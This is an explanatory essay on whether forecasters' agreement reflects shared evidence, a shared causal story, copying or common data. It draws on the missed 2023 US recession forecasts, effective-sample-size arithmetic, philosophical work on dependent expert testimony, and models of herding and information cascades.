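# Telling narrative-driven consensus from evidence-driven consensus among forecasters

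## What does it mean to agree because of a shared story?

A consensus forecast is the average or median of many forecasters' answers. Newspapers publish consensus forecasts of economic growth, central banks regularly survey forecasters to collect them, and researchers now pool the forecasts of AI systems in the same way. "Consensus" can also mean that a group's forecasts lie close together. In either sense, agreement tends to make a forecast more persuasive, but whether it should depends on where the agreement came from. If forty forecasters each studied different evidence and reached the same answer, their agreement is a good reason to believe it. The same forty numbers would be a much weaker reason if the forecasters had all heard the same convincing explanation.

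Forecasts of a US recession in 2023 are a useful case because several surveys tracked them month by month and the recession did not happen.

### The recession forecast for 2023

In 2022 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates steeply to bring down inflation. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, which slows spending and can shrink the economy. In April 2022, Deutsche Bank became the first major bank to forecast a US recession for 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Investors predict US recession in 2023* (2022).

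Other economists grew more pessimistic as the year went on. In Bloomberg's monthly poll of a few dozen economists, the odds of a recession rose from 30% in June (Money, *The Odds of a Recession in 2023 Are Rising*, 2022) to 50% in September and 60% in October (National Mortgage News, *Odds of recession within next year climb to 60%, survey shows*). They reached 70% by mid-December. The 38 economists in that poll had a median forecast of 0.3% growth for 2023 (Fox Business, *Is the US economy headed for a recession in 2023?*, 2022). The odds in The Wall Street Journal's survey also rose, from 49% in July to 63% in October. Its economists expected gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) to shrink slightly in each of the first two quarters of 2023 (investingLive, 2022).

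These odds are averages of probabilities, not head counts. Cowen (2023), in *Why So Many Economists Were Wrong About Recession*, recalled a poll in which 85% of economists predicted a recession. If 85 economists in 100 each think a recession is 65% likely, a newspaper can truthfully report that 85% predict one, though none of them is sure of it.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters is a check on the press polls, and its forecasts were milder. The *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) gives a median forecast of 0.7% growth for 2023 from 38 panelists, with growth above zero in every quarter, so the median forecast did not include a recession. The panelists put the chance of a shrinking economy at between 44% and 49% for each quarter of the year.

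A median can hide a recession that most of the group expects. Suppose four of ten forecasters expect the economy to shrink in the first two quarters of a year, four expect it to shrink in the last two, and two expect steady growth. Eight of the ten forecast a recession, but six of the ten expect growth in any given quarter, so the median is positive all year. Something like this may have happened in late 2022, since the surveys differed on timing. The Journal's economists expected the dip early in 2023. The Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022), which had a separate and smaller panel, reported a median of 0.4% annualized growth for the first half of the year and a fall of 1.0% for the second.

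The economy grew in all four quarters. The first full set of official figures put growth for 2023 at 2.5%, according to Survey of Current Business' *GDP and the Economy* (2024). The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the figures, later raised this to 2.9% in its *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025), and it reopened the 2023 accounts again in September 2026. Both figures are at least three times the Philadelphia panel's median.

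The pessimists had relied largely on the history of disinflations, meaning periods when inflation falls. *Economic pessimists' bet on a 2023 recession failed* (Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz, 2023) looks back on the debate from the viewpoint of two economists who had taken the other side. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had held that bringing inflation down would take five years of 6% unemployment. Others pointed out that large falls in job openings had in the past meant large rises in unemployment. Still others thought that consumers were living on pandemic savings that would run out.

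The yield curve may be another example of a shared story. The government normally pays more to borrow for ten years than for three months. When that reverses, economists call the curve inverted, and many treat it as a warning because inversions came before earlier US recessions. The full release of the Philadelphia Fed's November survey, *Forecasters Predict Lower Growth and Higher Unemployment Rate* (2022), has a median forecast of an inverted curve in every quarter of 2023, with the ten-year yield about 0.3 percentage points below the three-month one. The panelists expected an inversion, but the survey doesn't show whether they reasoned from it, because it collects numbers without the reasons behind them.

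### Four ways to arrive at the same forecast

An observer in late 2022 could also look at dispersion, or how widely the forecasts were spread. A common measure is the interquartile range, the gap between the forecasts one quarter and three quarters of the way up a ranked list. Dispersion can be large even behind a confident headline. Foster (2023), in *Survey*, reported that in a December poll by the personal finance site Bankrate, the average odds of recession were 64%, but two economists gave 40% and one gave 100%. Small dispersion alone doesn't show why forecasters agree, and in 2022 at least four causes were consistent with the record.

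The economists may have had separate evidence. Economists use "private information" to mean information or analysis that only one forecaster has, and when many people with different private information reach the same answer, their agreement strongly supports it. Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, seems to be an example. In August 2022 he used the money supply to predict "one whopper of a recession in 2023". In a later email, which appears in the blog post *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn’t happen?*, he explained that the quantity of money had exploded after the pandemic began and had been falling since March 2022, and that he and his colleague John Greenwood expected the excess to run out in late 2023. Few economists now forecast this way, so his forecast was somewhat separate from those based on job openings. It was not fully separate,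 because the money supply was falling as a result of the Fed's tightening, which was everyone else's starting point too.

Forecasters may also agree because they all had the same evidence. Most information in macroeconomics is public, meaning that every forecaster in the group has it. The Philadelphia Fed sent its panelists the questionnaire on October 27, 2022 with the latest official data filled in, and had all the answers by November 8. The 38 forecasts were therefore based partly on the same table of figures, and if those figures are misleading, the forecasters will tend to err together (the next section covers this as error correlation). Counting more surveys doesn't solve this, because the panels overlap. For example, Daniil Manaenkov of the University of Michigan, whom the Journal quoted on its October survey, is also on the Philadelphia Fed's list of participants.

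Some of the forecasters may have herded, meaning they reported forecasts closer to the others' than their own information supported. Deutsche Bank made a prominent early recession forecast, and Bloomberg's odds then climbed through 50, 60, 65 and 70%, which is consistent with herding. But a run of bad news would also produce a steady climb, and there was one. Joselgina's *US Economists Say Probability of Recession Within One Year Rises* reported that by the time of the October polls the Fed had raised rates by three quarters of a point three times in a row.

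The anonymous survey gives a weak hint here. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the bank never attaches panelists' names to their forecasts, so a panelist can disagree with the others without risking embarrassment. The survey's median growth forecast was 0.7%, against 0.3% in Bloomberg's poll, as one would expect if economists in less private polls were keeping their forecasts close together. But the two polls were a month apart, at a time when economists were already lowering their forecasts. Anonymity also removes only the worry about reputation. Forecasters may also follow others because they sincerely believe the others know more, which is how information cascades start.

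Finally, the forecasters may have shared a narrative, a causal story that links events and leads to a prediction of what comes next. The narrative of 2022 was that the Fed could not bring inflation down without causing a downturn. In the Journal's October survey, 58.9% of economists thought the Fed would raise rates too far and weaken the economy needlessly, up from 45.6% in July (reprinted in EconomicGreenfield, *The October 2022 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey*, 2022). Manaenkov called a "soft landing", in which inflation falls without a recession, a "mythical outcome". The economist Jeffrey Frankel, who put the chance of a 2023 recession at about half, wrote that December that leading economists had spent most of the year "convincing themselves" that a global recession had begun or was close. He thought the slump had merely been put off (Frankel, 2022).

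Under this narrative, even good news supported the forecast of a downturn. Forecasters could take weak hiring as a sign that the downturn had begun, and strong hiring as a sign that the Fed would have to raise rates further, which would make the downturn worse when it came. Someone who reasons this way can follow the data closely and never find a reason to change the forecast.

### A working test

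All four causes can produce the same numbers, so looking harder at the numbers will not always separate them. It is more informative to change either the evidence or the way it is told, keep the other fixed, and see whether the forecasts move. In an evidence-driven consensus, the forecasts move when the evidence changes and stay put when only the telling changes. A narrative-driven consensus, which rests on a shared narrative more than on the evidence the forecasters hold between them, shows the opposite pattern.

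For the recession forecasts, the experiment might have given two groups of economists the same figures on inflation, interest rates, unemployment and job openings. One group would also read that every fast disinflation has led to job losses. The other would read the account that Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz favor, in which pandemic inflation arose because demand exceeded supply and faded as the two came back into balance. If the first group put the chance of recession at 65% and the second at 45%, the difference in story alone would account for 20 points. A third group would then get the job-loss story with more favorable figures. If its forecast were 60%, the better data would have lowered the forecast by only 5 points, and it would be fair to call the original consensus narrative-driven.

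The source has to stay the same across the groups, along with the facts. If the second account comes with a famous economist's name on it, a sensible reader should give the name some weight as evidence.

The same approach extends to the other causes of agreement, each with its own change:

| Cause of the agreement | What to change | What the forecasts should do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Withdraw one line of evidence, such as the money supply | Only the forecasters who used it move |
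| The same evidence | Revise the data that everyone uses | All move together |
| Copying | Hide the forecasters' numbers from one another | They spread apart |
| A shared story | Retell the same facts with a different causal account | All move, though no fact has changed |

Nobody ran this experiment on the economists of 2022, but half of it happened in 2023, when the evidence changed. The Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), released in February, reported a median growth forecast for 2023 of 1.3%, up from 0.7%. By November, the median was 2.4%, according to the *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023). The February change is more telling, because by November most of the year was already on record. Recession odds hardly moved. According to Carlsson-Szlezak and Swartz, the consensus was 65% for most of 2023.

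That stubbornness looks like the effect of a shared story, and it may have been, but there is also an innocent explanation. Polls like Bloomberg's ask about the next twelve months, so the period they cover moves forward with each poll, and an economist who thinks a recession is merely late can keep answering 65% without contradiction. Hanke openly did something similar. When the excess money took longer to run out than he had assumed, he kept his model and still predicted a recession, but moved it to late 2024. GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.9% in the last quarter of 2024, fell by 0.6% in the next and then rose by 3.8%, according to BEA's 2025 figures.

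### Whether the forecast was right is a separate matter

The consensus for 2023 was wrong, but that doesn't show it came from a story. Odds of 65% leave a 35% chance of no recession, and a single miss can't show that such odds were unreasonable. Good evidence can also mislead. In late 2022 the official figures showed that the economy had shrunk for two consecutive quarters earlier that year. After BEA's later revisions, the second of those quarters shows growth of 0.6%, and growth for the whole of 2022 has risen from 1.9% to 2.5%. Even a panel that relied only on the published data would have started from an economy that looked weaker than it was.

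A narrative can also be true. The account of supply and demand coming back into line is a causal story, just as the pessimists' was, and it fitted 2023 better. If most economists had adopted it in 2022 because it was appealing, their consensus would have been narrative-driven and roughly right. So whether a forecast comes true doesn't show why forecasters agreed on it. Likewise, showing that forecasters agree because of a shared story makes their agreement weaker evidence for the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

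The two kinds of consensus also do not divide cleanly, because evidence always needs some interpretation. An inverted yield curve is a gap between two interest rates. Reading it as a sign of recession requires an account of why such gaps came before past recessions and why the present resembles the past. The argument from job openings had the same structure. The fall in openings and the old link between openings and unemployment were facts, but it was an assumption that the link would hold after a pandemic. Openings fell by 3.3 million, and unemployment stayed near its lowest level in decades. Every forecaster had to make some assumption about whether the link would hold.

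The result of the working test is therefore a matter of degree. If a panel's recession odds fall by 30 points when the data improve and by 5 when someone retells the story, the panel is mostly following evidence. If those two numbers are swapped, it is mostly following the story. Many real panels probably fall somewhere in between.

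## How much does agreement prove when forecasters are not independent?

Thirty-eight economists answered the Philadelphia Fed's survey in late 2022, and all of them had the same table of official figures in front of them. If they had worked from separate evidence, their average would have deserved far more trust than any one forecast. Because they did not, the 38 were worth fewer independent forecasters. A short formula can be used to calculate how many, and the results are surprisingly small.

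### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose n forecasters predict the same quantity, such as next year's growth, and each forecast equals the true value plus an error. Assume that the errors average zero, so nobody leans consistently high or low, that they all have the same variance, σ², and that any two forecasters' errors have the same correlation, r. The variance is the average squared error, and its square root, σ, is roughly the size of a typical miss. If r is 0, one person's miss doesn't help predict anyone else's, and if r is 1, everyone misses by the same amount in the same direction.

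The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. To find its variance, add the variance of every error to the covariance of every pair, and divide by n². There are n variances of σ² each, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of rσ² each, so:

variance of the average's error = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

When r is 0, the variance of the average forecast is σ²/n, so it falls as forecasters are added. When r is 1, the variance is σ², and forecasters after the first add no information.

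Now compare this with a panel of m independent forecasters, whose average would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Forecasters on the panel | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
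| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Upper limit (1/r) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Fifty forecasters count as about 4.6 independent ones if their errors correlate at 0.2, and as about 2 if they correlate at 0.5. If the correlation is r, a panel of any size counts as at most 1/r independent forecasters, so polling more people of the same kind soon adds almost no information. Five forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.2 count for more than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.5.

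In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that positive dependence among sources can badly reduce the precision of their combined information. They also found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly, and that even a very large number of sources can be worth considerably less than perfect information.

The assumption of equal correlations is harmless, because if the pairs differ, r can be replaced with their average correlation. The assumption that errors are zero on average matters more. If every forecaster is biased in the same direction, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the bias, and the true error is larger than the formula implies.

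The same arithmetic explains why a tight cluster of forecasts is a poor guide to accuracy. We can split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares, with variance rσ², and a part of their own, with variance (1 − r)σ². The shared part moves all the forecasts together, so their spread comes only from the individual parts.

Suppose 38 forecasters' growth forecasts are each typically off by 2 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the forecasts have a standard deviation of about 2 points, and their average is typically off by 0.3. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points but the average is typically off by 1.8, so the forecasters agree more closely even though their average is less accurate.

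Forecasts can also be close together because all the forecasters are good. An observer can't distinguish this from a large shared error using a single round of forecasts. Estimating r requires the forecasters' past errors on many questions, which is also how researchers estimate it for AI systems.

### Honest forecasters and the public figure

Forecasters' errors can be strongly correlated even when nobody copies anybody. Suppose ten forecasters all see the same public signal, such as the latest official GDP figure, and each also has one private signal, such as conversations with clients. The errors in these eleven signals are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. The forecasters have no other information. Because each forecaster's two signals are equally precise, a sensible forecaster reports the midpoint between them.

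The average of the ten reports is half public signal, because each report is. Each private signal makes up half of one report, so its weight in the average is 1/20. The best estimate would give all eleven signals the same weight, 1/11, because they are equally good. The average therefore gives the public signal five and a half times the weight it should have.

If ten forecasters each average one shared public signal with one private signal, and all eleven signals have independent errors with variance 1, the error variance of the panel's average is 1/4 from the public signal plus 10 × 1/400 from the private ones, or 0.275. Weighting all eleven signals equally would give the best estimate, with a variance of 1/11, or about 0.09. The panel's average is therefore only as accurate as an average of about 3.6 independent signals. More forecasters would barely help, since the public signal keeps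 its weight of one half however many join. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, and it comes entirely from honest people using the same good information.

If the official figure is 2 points too low, it lowers the average by a full point but the best estimate by less than 0.2. The 2022 growth figures that BEA later revised upward contained an error of this kind, and every forecaster shared it.

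If the ten forecasters ignore the public figure and report only their private signals, each forecast gets worse, with an error variance of 1 instead of 1/2, but the average gets much better, with an error variance of 0.1 instead of 0.275. Relying on public information therefore improves individual forecasts but worsens their average, and a survey that ranks panelists on individual accuracy will encourage them to do this. Whoever collects the forecasts can correct for some of the shared information, for example by also asking forecasters what they expect the others to say, but a plain average does not correct for any of it.

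By the working test, this consensus is evidence-driven, because revising the public figure would move all ten forecasts. It still supports the forecast much less than agreement among ten forecasters would suggest.

### Where the correlation comes from

Real forecasters use many indicators. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models how strongly two judges' answers should correlate, given the pieces of information, or "cues", that they rely on. The correlation depends on two features of the environment, which are the number of cues and how strongly the cues correlate with one another. It also depends on how far the judges differentiate between cues, what weights they give them, and how reliable the judges are. The correlation between the cues turned out to be central.

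So forecasters can have highly correlated views without looking at the same series. One economist may follow the money supply and another mortgage rates, but the Federal Reserve moves both, so an unusual year for the Fed will mislead both economists.

The model concerns the correlation between judgments, which differs slightly from the correlation between errors. Two excellent judges will often agree simply because both are usually right. A low correlation is not always good, either. An erratic judge correlates less with the others only because of noise, which adds no information to the panel.

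During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined many research teams' forecasts into a single ensemble forecast. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) compared the errors that a subset of the teams' models made in forecasting weekly case counts. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the correlation within groups was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. They attribute this to shared methods and data, since most teams used one of a few methods and most relied on the same counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Only a few added other data, such as data on people's movements or on the virus in wastewater.

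Dudley and Eisenberg use scores for 28 models from April 2020 to November 2021. A score is the model's average error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the latest observation, so lower is better. The median model scored 0.87 and the best scored 0.67. The ensemble, which combined the models, scored 0.66, which is 34% better than the naive forecast and about 1% better than the best single model.

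For comparison, they imagine 28 weaker models that each score 0.95 but make unbiased, independent errors. They calculate that the ensemble would score 0.03, a gain of 97%. That gain is too high because they divide the average error by 28, when only the variance shrinks by that much. The typical error shrinks by the square root of 28, or about 5.3, so the ensemble would score 0.18, a gain of 82%. That is still far more than 34%, even though the individual models are worse.

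The effective-number formula comes close to the observed result. At a correlation of 0.60, 28 models count as 1.6 independent ones. Dividing the median score of 0.87 by the square root of 1.6 gives about 0.68, and the actual score was 0.66. Some of that closeness must be luck, because the correlations come from forecasts of cases and the scores from forecasts of deaths, the periods differ, and the models were not equally good. But it suggests that combining the 28 models helped about as much as combining two independent ones.

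The ensemble was still useful. Nobody knew in April 2020 which model would turn out best, and relying on the median model would have produced errors about a third larger than the ensemble's.

Shared data would be enough to explain the correlation in these models, and so would shared methods. A shared method is rather like a shared story, since many epidemic models move people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and their equations therefore contain an account of how epidemics spread. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether data or methods caused it. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two doctors who make the same diagnosis. They may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. Any of these could produce the same correlation, but their effects would differ in other circumstances.

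### What a follower's agreement adds

Averages suit forecasts of quantities, but Bayes' rule is more convenient for questions about whether something is true or will happen. Philosophers have used it to work out how much evidence a second opinion provides.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it makes sense to side with the one who has more supporters. His main example against counting supporters is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Another is a rumor, which doesn't become more credible when you hear it from a fourth person if all four heard it from the same place.

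Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, so that their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. One endorsement takes even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second expert of the same quality independently reaches the same view, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second expert copied the first, the second endorsement was certain whether the claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

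Goldman's argument is more general than the guru case. Write X and Y for the two experts. The likelihood ratio for their joint endorsement of a claim is:

[P(X endorses, if true) × P(Y endorses, given that X does, if true)] / [P(X endorses, if false) × P(Y endorses, given that X does, if false)]

The two terms for Y cancel whenever they are equal, even if they are below 100%. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time, or 40%, whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement supports X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

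Agreement from a forecaster who partly copies another is still evidence, but weaker evidence than independent agreement. Suppose Y copies X half the time and otherwise thinks independently, with the same 80% accuracy. Y then agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong. Agreement is therefore 1.5 times as likely when X is right, which raises the odds that X is right from 4:1 to 6:1, and the probability from 80% to 86%.

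If the 38 economists in Bloomberg's December 2022 poll had each started at even odds and reached 70% on separate evidence, their combined evidence would have put the odds of a recession at nearly a hundred trillion to one. Nobody thought the odds were that high, and anyone who read the poll as a 70% chance of recession was already assuming that the economists had mostly the same evidence.

A larger group of experts can provide weaker evidence than a smaller one. Three independent experts, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, multiply the odds by 64. Ten experts on the other side who all copy one leader divide the odds by only 4, so the combined evidence favors the three by 16 to 1. Goldman rejects the suggestion that a layperson may presume independence until there is reason to doubt it, because people in the same field so often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third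 parties.

Agreement between forecasters who share evidence without copying each other proves less than independent agreement but more than copied agreement. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, two friends say that there will be a storm tomorrow. Weather reports are right 80% of the time, and each friend is a somewhat unreliable messenger. The first friend's word raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's word raises it to 82% if the two heard different weather reports, but only to 76% if they heard the same one. The second friend still helps a little when they heard the same report, because their agreement makes it more likely that the first passed it on correctly. But no number of friends who heard the same report could raise the probability above 80%, because the report itself is only that reliable.

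That calculation requires knowing who heard what, which readers of consensus forecasts usually don't know. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has heard from the other two and passes on a single verdict. Even a listener who knows that the other two heard the same report can't work out how much the verdict is worth, because that depends on how well Danny allowed for the overlap. A newspaper reader who sees only a headline probability is in the same position.

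### Can a follower's opinion still count?

Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) rejects the principle behind the guru argument and defends, with qualifications, going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* explains the objection with a weather forecaster. Some people who repeat the forecaster's prediction may know nothing about meteorology and still be good judges of meteorologists. If they follow this forecaster because of a strong record, their agreement is evidence about the forecaster's reliability, and so indirectly about the weather.

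When forecasters follow a leader, their agreement can be evidence that the leader is good, but this adds only limited support for the prediction. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 80% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Starting from even odds, the leader's prediction has a 65% chance of being right. If a good judge of forecasters then decides to follow this leader, and that raises the chance that the leader is good to 90%, the prediction's chance of being right rises to 77%. More such followers can push it towards 80% but no further, because they can show only that the leader is good. If ten independent forecasters who are each right 80% of the time agreed, the chance would be above 99.999%.

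In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey denied that fully dependent opinions are worthless when they come from "epistemic peers", meaning people with equal evidence and equal ability. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her case with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad used his judgment, by checking the answer or considering whether Beth was reliable, his agreement is worth something. If he copied blindly, he was irrational and so not Beth's peer, which explains why his answer is worthless without a general rule about dependence.

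Barnett replies that the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. Suppose Chad would correct half of Beth's mistakes. They might then have disagreed, so their agreement is evidence that her answer is right. If Beth is right 80% of the time, Chad's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that she is right from 80% to 89%. If Chad looks the answer over but never changes anything, his agreement adds nothing, however conscientious he seems. If he copies because he has found Beth reliable, the useful evidence is his good opinion of her, which would be just as useful if he had missed the exam.

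Barnett's other example bears directly on shared stories. Millions of people tell male chickens from female ones by how the chickens strut, while Dawn goes by their head movements. Each method works 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and the millions judge it male. Barnett concludes that an onlooker should be about evenly split, because the millions' opinions count as a single application of one method. This holds even though they may never have met, may each have discovered the method alone, and each have good reason to trust it.

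A narrative-driven consensus works like this example, with a rule such as "fast disinflation always costs jobs" in place of the strut. Economists who hold that rule will make the same forecast from the same figures whether or not they read each other's work. Surveying more of them shows how popular the rule is, but gives no evidence about whether it holds this time.

An observer can apply Barnett's idea by trying to write down the next bank's forecast before opening it. If the guess is nearly always right, the remaining forecasts add very little. But a forecast can be unpredictable and still worthless. In one version of Barnett's example, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, but it differs from Beth's only by chance.

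### When a dependent report is worth more

*Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) describes cases in which dependence increases the value of an opinion, unlike in the examples so far. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate a plane crash that has a 50% chance of having been caused by sabotage. Working alone, each is wrong 20% of the time. In one version, Bailey sees Campbell's report before writing her own. The researchers assume that this halves her error rate to 10% if Campbell is right and doubles it to 40% if Campbell is wrong.

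| What the observer hears | Probability of sabotage if Bailey worked alone | Probability if Bailey had seen Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Only Bailey's report, which finds sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey finds sabotage, Campbell does not | 50% | 60% |
| Both find sabotage | 94% | 90% |

Independence makes Bailey's and Campbell's reports stronger evidence only when the two agree. If the observer hears from Bailey alone, her report is more valuable when she has seen Campbell's, because it then reflects some of his information as well as hers.

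In the case where the two disagree, Bailey reported sabotage despite knowing that Campbell had found none. If there was sabotage, Campbell had to be wrong (20%) and Bailey had to resist his mistake (60%), which makes 12%. If there was none, Campbell was right (80%) and Bailey went wrong despite knowing the correct answer (10%), which makes 8%. The odds of sabotage are therefore 12 to 8, a probability of 60%. *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, other things being equal, dependent reports can support a hypothesis more than independent ones when an observer has only some of the reports or when the reports conflict.

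People don't find this intuitive. In the 2018 study, researchers described the crash to 200 Americans and asked them how often Bailey would err after seeing a correct or an incorrect report from Campbell. The researchers then used each person's answers to work out which version should support sabotage more strongly. When the two experts disagreed, participants gave the answer that followed from their own estimates 36% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random among the three possible answers.

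The result depends on how the other report affects the person who reads it. Bailey gains from Campbell's report because she is much more likely to accept it when it is right than when it is wrong. If she instead copied him half the time and otherwise made up her own mind, the advantage would disappear, and the probability would return to 80% given her report alone and 50% given a disagreement. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how much a second report should change an expert's error rate.

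Dissent from a known consensus can be valuable to a reader of forecasts. The two economists in Bankrate's poll who put the chance of recession at 40%, far below the average, almost certainly knew that a recession was widely expected. If they had considered the majority's reasons and found them unconvincing, their 40% deserved more weight than the same number from someone who hadn't heard the argument. But forecasters sometimes exaggerate their differences from the consensus to get noticed, and if these two did so, their estimate deserved less weight.

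## Why do forecasters move towards one another?

Forecasters who can see each other's numbers often end up closer together than their own information would put them. They may have a good reason, since the others may know something they don't. They may also be protecting themselves, because an analyst who is wrong along with everybody else is less likely to be fired than one who is wrong alone. But prizes and publicity tend to go to forecasters who stand apart, so forecasters sometimes exaggerate their differences instead.

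### Following people who may know more

Perfectly rational people can herd even when they have no reputation to protect. In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their private information and follows those who chose earlier. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently worked out how this happens.

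Suppose economists announce one after another whether they expect a recession, and the odds are even before anyone speaks. Each economist has a private signal that is right two times in three. Each hears the earlier announcements but not the reasons for them.

Ann speaks first and follows her signal, so Bob can work out her signal from her announcement. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same announcement. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin.

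Carol speaks third, and in this case Ann and Bob have both announced a recession. If a recession is coming, Ann announces one with probability 2/3. Bob then does the same with probability 5/6, either because his signal agrees (2/3) or because it disagrees and the coin lands that way (1/6). The probability that both announce a recession is therefore 5/9. If no recession is coming, the corresponding probabilities are 1/3 for Ann and 2/3 for Bob, or 2/9 for both. The two announcements therefore put the odds of a recession at 5 to 2. If Carol's own signal points to no recession, it halves the odds to 5 to 4. A recession is still more likely than not, so she announces one too.

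Carol would have announced a recession whatever her signal was, so her announcement gives the fourth economist no new information. The fourth economist is therefore in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone later in the line. The odds will still be 5 to 2 after a hundred economists have announced a recession.

If Ann and Bob disagree, Carol is back where Ann started and the process begins again. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is about 1 in 2,000. Five correct cascades start for every two wrong ones, so the group ends up wrong 29% of the time, compared with 33% for Ann on her own. If 100 economists had all announced their signals without listening to each other, the majority would have been wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Even if signals are right 80% of the time, the cascade is wrong 1 time in 7.

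Banerjee gives an extreme example with two restaurants. Diners initially think restaurant A is slightly more likely to be better (51% to 49%). Of 100 diners, 99 have private signals favoring B, but the one whose signal favors A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first diner's, so she goes by the 51% and picks A. Everyone after her does the same. If she had followed her own signal, the third diner would have chosen B, and so would all the rest. Banerjee calls the harm she does to later diners by ignoring her signal the "herd externality". He finds that a group might agree in advance to stop its first few members from seeing what anyone else chose.

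Cascades also break easily. The odds never get beyond 5 to 2, so one published figure as reliable as a private signal can bring them down to 5 to 4. The next economist whose private signal points the other way will then act on it. Forecasters who share a story, however, can fit unwelcome news into it, as those expecting a recession did with strong hiring in 2022. If the consensus of 65% in 2023 had been a cascade, a year of good news should have broken it fairly quickly.

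Cascade theory applies less well to numerical forecasts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that a full cascade usually needs a coarse choice, such as yes or no. If Ann reports a 67% chance of recession and Bob reports 50%, Carol can work out both of their signals. So the theory fits an economist's decision to call a recession better than it fits a growth forecast given to a decimal place. Numerical forecasters can still give too little weight to what they know, but their forecasts reveal some of it.

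### Protecting a reputation

Forecasters may also move towards one another to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantive information of their own. In their model, nobody knows which managers are able. Able managers tend to receive the same signal because their signals reflect the truth, while the others receive noise. A manager who contradicts an earlier one therefore looks less able. If both make the same bad investment, observers can attribute it to bad luck.

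Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, applied similar reasoning to analysts who forecast companies' earnings. Because their pay depends on how able their clients think they are, analysts stay closer to earlier expectations, and to other analysts' published forecasts, than their information justifies.

The labor market seems to give younger analysts good reason to stay close to the consensus. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts far from the consensus, even when accuracy was the same. As one would expect, inexperienced analysts strayed less from the consensus. In an earlier version, a 1998 working paper, Hong, Kubik and Solomon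 also found that older analysts tended to publish first.

Ability could explain part of the difference, since inexperienced analysts may have less private information on which to base bold forecasts. But herding also seems to follow changes in an analyst's situation. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after moving to a new employer, possibly because the workplace is unfamiliar. The study found no significant overall effect on accuracy.

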